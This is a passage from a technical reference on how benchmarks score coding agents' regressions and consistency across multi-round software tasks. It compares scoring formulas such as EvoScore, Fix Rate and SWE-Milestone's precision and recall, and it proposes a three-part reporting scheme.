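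The low figure for Claude Code may partly reflect who makes the repairs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that people opened only 27% of the confirmed fixes to agents' changes, compared with 89% of the fixes to human changes. The same agent opened most of the remaining fixes to agents' changes. A study that counts only human bug fixes would therefore miss many faults in agent code. Xia and Miller found that people made more than half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines, but agents still made close to half.

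These studies offer only indirect evidence on whether review helps. In Xia and Miller's data, when the share of pull requests merged without review was 10 percentage points higher, agent lines changed about 6% more often relative to human lines. That measure includes all changes, not only fixes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within a project, agent changes with ten times as many review comments had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. Difficult changes probably get more comments and have more bugs, so neither result shows the effect of review itself.

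### How often human fixes go wrong

People also break software when they repair it. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011) studied fixes for bugs found after release in four large operating systems. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of those fixes were incorrect and affected users, according to *An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities* (2022). In 27% of the incorrect fixes, the developer had never worked on the files involved. A coding agent that starts each task in a new conversation has a similar disadvantage, although it can read the files before it edits them.

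More recent figures are much lower. In *SoK* (2026), at least 2.1% of the fixes for 6,946 operating-system kernel bugs later needed repair. This is a minimum because a bad fix is counted only when its repair is also in the collection.

The gap between 2.1% and 24.4% probably reflects differences in definitions and samples more than any improvement in programmers. The agents' 3.68% isn't comparable with the 2011 range, because it covers merged changes of every kind, including new features, and counts only fixes that arrived within 30 days. Measured the same way, the human rate was lower, at 2.34%.

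## How to score consistency over time

Records of real use rarely show whether an agent missed a requirement or broke old behaviour. A benchmark's tests can show this, but researchers usually combine the test results into a single score, and some ways of combining them hide regressions completely.

### Stopping, continuing or resetting after a failed round

When an agent fails one round of a longer task, a benchmark can end the run, send the next instruction anyway, or replace the agent's workspace with a correct one.

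| After a failed round | Question it answers | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | How long does the agent's work stay correct? | Later regressions and repairs |
| Continue in the agent's workspace | What state is the software in if nobody checks it? | Whether the agent could have made a later change to correct code |
| Reset to the reference state | Can the agent make this change to correct code? | How the agent's earlier mistakes affect its later work |

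Suppose the online shop's agent handles the correction by raising the free-delivery threshold to 51, so the shop wrongly charges for delivery on an order of 50.50. If the benchmark stops there, the agent never attempts the switch to weight-based fees. If the benchmark continues, the agent may replace the whole price rule and remove its own mistake. If the benchmark resets the code, the agent starts from the correct threshold, and the result shows only whether the agent can make the switch.

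EvoCode-Bench stops at the first failed round when measuring MT@4 and starts every round from the reference state when measuring SR. Shen and colleagues defend stopping because the first failed round is where the workspace first breaks a current requirement, which makes the cause easier to find. Results from later rounds would depend on both following the new instruction and repairing old damage. For instance, a program that no longer builds would fail every later round, whatever the instruction. Stopping early also saves money. Even so, the multi-round runs used about 24.4 billion tokens.

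These are good reasons to stop if the aim is to explain first failures. But stopping discards most of the evidence about regressions over the life of a project, and Shen and colleagues accept that it may underrate agents that can recover. The score also depends on the order of the instructions. An agent that can't handle one instruction out of ten scores 10% if it comes second and 80% if it comes ninth.

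BOBA-Bench continues after a failure because users who don't notice a fault will send the next request. Its results also show the drawback that worries Shen and colleagues. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, something new went wrong on about 9% of requests, but about 26% count as incomplete because a missed requirement counts against every later request until the agent repairs it.

The benchmark runs the same tests on the code the agent received and the code it submitted, which separates new faults from old ones. This answers much of the objection to continuing from faulty code, but an old fault can still make the next change harder. Measuring that effect requires a comparison with the same change made to correct code.

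*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models in two ways on 98 pieces of work from seven open-source projects. Models scored over 80% when each piece started from the project's real code, but the best score was 38% when the agent kept building on its own code. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

Shen and colleagues also considered resetting only after a failure. They rejected this as a main score because the agent would then be building on code it had not written. A benchmark can use both approaches, however, by copying the workspace, then continuing in one copy and resetting the other.

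### SWE-CI and its net count of passing tests

A benchmark that continues after failures still needs a formula for partial success. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses one based on the number of passing tests. It has 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. Each task gives the agents an old version of a project and the tests from a later version. The two versions are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart, and the developers changed at least 500 lines of source code in between.

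Two agents, normally running the same model, share the work. The "Architect" studies the tests that the current code fails and writes at most five requirements in ordinary language. The "Programmer" then edits the code to meet them. Neither agent may run tests. A separate program runs them after each iteration, and the Architect sees the new failures. The loop lasts at most 20 iterations.

To score a version c of the code, Chen and colleagues count the tests it passes, n(c), and compare this with the starting version c₀ and the developers' later version c\*. They call the result the normalised change:

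a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) ÷ (n(c\*) − n(c₀)), if n(c) ≥ n(c₀)

a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) ÷ n(c₀), if n(c) < n(c₀)

A score of 1 means the code passes as many tests as the developers' version, 0 means no net change, and −1 means it passes no tests. The two denominators keep the score between −1 and 1, but they give gains and losses different weights. If the old version passes 100 tests and the developers' version passes 120, a net gain of ten tests scores 0.5 and a net loss of ten scores −0.1.

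EvoScore combines the normalised changes from all N iterations into a weighted average:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱ a(cᵢ) ÷ Σ γⁱ, for i = 1 to N

With γ = 1, every iteration counts equally, and a larger γ gives later iterations more weight. An agent that scores 0.6 three times has an EvoScore of 0.6 for any γ. One that scores 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 also gets 0.6 with γ = 1, but 0.77 with γ = 2. Chen and colleagues intend the extra weight to reward code that stays easy to change, but it rewards any run that ends well, including one that merely started slowly.

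As γ grows large, EvoScore approaches the normalised change of the final iteration. Chen and colleagues describe this limiting case as the solved rate, which is the share of tasks in which the agents meet every requirement. That isn't quite right, because a task that ends halfway to the target adds 0.5 to the limit but nothing to the solved rate.

The paper also reports a zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which no passing test ever broke. Most of the 20 models avoided all regressions in under a quarter of tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. Regressions became more frequent in later iterations for 12 of the 20 models, which is too close to half to establish a general trend.

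The ban on running tests probably raised these regression counts, since an agent that can't run tests can't directly check whether it has broken one. In BOBA-Bench, where agents could run tests and the models were newer, 57% to 77% of attempts had no regression. The two sets of tasks are too different to show how much of the gap comes from better models.

### Three prices for a broken test

The zero-regression rate is separate from EvoScore, which uses only the net number of passing tests. If 100 tests pass and the target is 120, an agent that gains ten of the 20 missing tests and breaks none scores 0.5. An agent that gains 18 and breaks eight gets the same score, although it has implemented nearly all the new behaviour and damaged some of the old.

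*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) penalizes broken tests much more severely. In each of its 48 tasks, the agent receives a project's release notes and must bring the code up to the next version. The benchmark's Fix Rate is the share of fail-to-pass tests that pass after the agent's edit, but it drops to zero if any pass-to-pass test fails.

Deng and colleagues take a middle course and calculate two measures before combining them:

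Recall = new tests fixed ÷ new tests required

Precision = (new tests fixed + 1) ÷ (new tests fixed + old tests broken + 1)

Score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table applies all three formulas to the same invented results, assuming that all 100 old tests are still required.

| New tests passed, of 20 | Old tests broken, of 100 | Normalised change | SWE-Milestone score | Fix Rate |
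|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that gained 18 tests but broke eight has the same normalised change as the careful agent, a higher SWE-Milestone score and a Fix Rate of zero. A team that cares mainly about new features could reasonably prefer a different formula from a team that runs a payment system. But nobody can work out the number of broken tests from any of these scores alone.

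Fix Rate penalizes regressions, but a score of zero can mean either that the agent did nothing or that it implemented the whole release and broke one test among hundreds. GPT-5.4, for example, fully resolved 25% of the tasks and had a Fix Rate of 34%. Those figures don't show how much of the remaining 66% was lost to regressions.

Le and colleagues also publish separate rates for fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Models with higher rates on one tend to have lower rates on the other, and the researchers suggest that work on new behaviour may damage old behaviour. But for 8 of the 11 models run in the OpenHands harness, the two rates add up exactly to the share of edits that applied without error. Independent pass rates would hardly ever add up this way, so the trade-off may come from how the researchers calculated the rates.

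Precision in SWE-Milestone can also be low when an agent breaks few of the old tests. Each piece of work has on average about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that passes all 17 new tests and breaks 17 old ones has a precision of only 51%, although it has broken just 0.3% of the old tests. Claude Opus 4.6's precision of 38% in Claude Code therefore doesn't mean that most of the old software stopped working.

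Deng and colleagues found that agents kept implementing new behaviour at a fairly steady rate, while precision levelled off. They conclude that agents mainly struggle to prevent regressions. But the formula appears to take its list of old tests from the project's real history. If so, a test broken early and never repaired counts as broken again each time. Their analysis of Opus 4.6 also shows that inherited failures make up a larger share of the total later on. The result is good evidence that damage persists, but weaker evidence that agents cause new damage more often as a project grows.

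### What a high success rate means over 20 rounds

Even an accurate score for one round is a poor guide to how a long project will turn out. If an agent succeeds on each round with probability p, and the rounds are independent, it completes n rounds without a failure with probability pⁿ.

| Success per round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
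| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

To have a 90% chance of getting through 20 rounds cleanly, an agent can fail only about one round in 200.

The same calculation works for regressions alone. BOBA-Bench's agents broke older behaviour on about 2.5% of requests. If those regressions were independent, about 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰) of 20-request chains would have at least one. The observed average was about 35%.

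Failures cluster in difficult projects, so clean runs are more common than the formula predicts. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, all ten models completed the same 16% of the chains on their first attempt, and all ten failed another 16%. If the models had succeeded independently, fewer than one chain would have had the same result for all ten. For example, an agent that succeeds on 99% of rounds in half its projects and 91% in the other half still averages 95%, but it completes 20 rounds cleanly in about 48% of projects. A benchmark should therefore measure how often agents complete whole runs cleanly, as well as estimating this from the average success rate per round.

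### Best-of-four and final-state scores

An agent with a 50% chance of passing each attempt would earn credit 94% of the time on a best-of-four score such as MT@4, but it would pass all four attempts only 6% of the time. Such a score can't distinguish this agent well from one that nearly always succeeds.

Agents become less consistent as tasks go on. At round 3 of EvoCode-Bench, at least one of four attempts passed for 26.9% of model and task pairs, but all four passed for only 7.7%. Shen and colleagues found that among pairs with at least one pass, the share where all four attempts passed fell from 67% at round 1 to 20% at round 5.

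Best-of-several scores are useful when someone can run several attempts and reliably recognise a good one. For a user who makes one attempt, they can rank models in the wrong order. In BOBA-Bench, GPT-6 Astra completed 53.2% of chains on an average attempt and GLM-5.3-Flash completed 51.1%. GLM-5.3-Flash completed 77.5% of chains at least once in eight attempts, compared with 63.9% for GPT-6 Astra, but it was less likely to repeat a success.

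A score based only on the final code misses failures that happen along the way. In the shop example, the agent set the threshold at 51, so its code overcharges customers until the weight-based rule replaces the price rule. If the agent makes that change correctly, the final code passes every test and the agent gets full credit. BOBA-Bench's strict score, which also requires no failures at earlier steps, was 10 to 15 points lower than its final-state score.

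*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* attributes this gap to agents repairing their mistakes before the end. Some of the gap may come from cases like the shop's, where a later request made the broken behaviour obsolete. Software in daily use needs the stricter score, but a final-state score is enough if nobody uses the software until the last round.

### Retiring old tests without losing sight of old behaviour

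All these scores depend on which old tests still count. In EvoCode-Bench, when an instruction replaces earlier behaviour, the builders manually replace the old check with one for the new behaviour, and reviewers confirm that every check follows from a current requirement. SWE-CI uses only the later version's tests, starting with the first iteration, so agents never have to preserve behaviour that those tests contradict.

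BOBA-Bench automatically retires tests when the developers' own code stops passing them, which happened in 255 of its 280 chains. Automatic retirement is practical for thousands of requests, but it also removes tests that fail because the developers broke something by accident. And after a test for replaced behaviour is retired, there may be no test left to check that the old behaviour is gone.

The specifications in BOBA-Bench have the same gap. The model that wrote them was told to include only behaviour that the new tests exercise. If the developers deleted an old option without testing for its absence, the agent would not be asked to delete it or penalized for keeping it.

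Stale behaviour can then pass easily. In round 10 of the `dpipe` task, a test that reads the two new manifest fields passes even if the old `blake2b` field is still there. Catching the leftover field requires a test that checks for its absence.

Retired tests are a good starting point for such checks. The shop's price rule had two branches, a fee of 5 for cheaper orders and free delivery for more expensive ones. After the switch to weight-based fees, the suite needs at least one order from each old branch, because the agent may remove one branch and leave the other. If the user wants to keep the old behaviour as an option, like `--keep-going` in `buildctl`, the check should cover only the default setting.

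### Reporting three results for each kind of instruction

The scheme below is this reference's own inference from these studies, and none of them has tested it. It records three results for every round that an agent attempts:

- **Change made:** all tests of the newly required behaviour pass.
- **Old behaviour removed:** all checks that the replaced behaviour has gone pass. This doesn't apply to extensions, which replace nothing.
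- **Rest preserved:** every test that passed before the round, and is still required, passes after it.

Researchers would report each result separately for extensions, corrections and conflicts, as a share of the rounds it applies to. The third result resembles FeatureLoop's measure of whether working requirements stayed working. It includes only tests that passed at the start of the round, so an old fault doesn't count as a new regression.

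The next table applies the scheme to the agent mistakes from the delivery-fee example. Each instruction starts from a correct version of the shop.

| Instruction and mistake | Change made | Old behaviour removed | Rest preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension: the express button isn't connected to the fee | No: an express order of 20 pays 5 | Not applicable | Yes: standard orders of 20, 50 and 80 are unchanged |
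| Correction: the threshold becomes 51 | Yes: an order of 50 pays 5 | Yes: the same test shows that it no longer ships free | No: an order of 50.01 pays 5 |
| Conflict: the line for free delivery above 50 remains | Yes: light parcels pay 4, and a 3 kg order worth 20 pays 9 | No: a 3 kg order worth 80 ships free | Yes: both express orders still pay 12 |

The cheap 3 kg order is a new test. It shows whether a failure on the 3 kg order worth 80 means that the old rule remains or that the agent never added the higher fee for heavy parcels.

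A simple pass rate would hide these differences. The agent passes five of six tests after the correction and five of six after the conflict, although it caused a regression in one case and left stale behaviour in the other. An all-or-nothing score would also hide them, because all three instructions would score zero.

For a correction as small as the shop's, one test can show both whether the change was made and whether the old behaviour is gone. These two results can differ when the old behaviour appears in several places, as with the omitted and empty normalisation methods in round 12 of `dpipe`.

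Many rounds combine two kinds of instruction, so researchers should label the individual tests as well as the round. In round 5 of `dpipe`, a wrong `lineage` command would count against the extension, and leftover checksum files would count against the conflict. A regression in such a round may not be clearly linked to either instruction, so researchers should report preservation separately for mixed rounds.

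The scheme would need more tests than most benchmarks have, especially checks for removed behaviour, which someone usually has to write by hand. Splitting the results also leaves fewer rounds in each group, so the number of rounds should appear beside every percentage. The share of single attempts with no failure in any round would show how reliable the agent is over a whole project. Also running the same instructions from the reference state would show which failures depend on the agent's earlier work.
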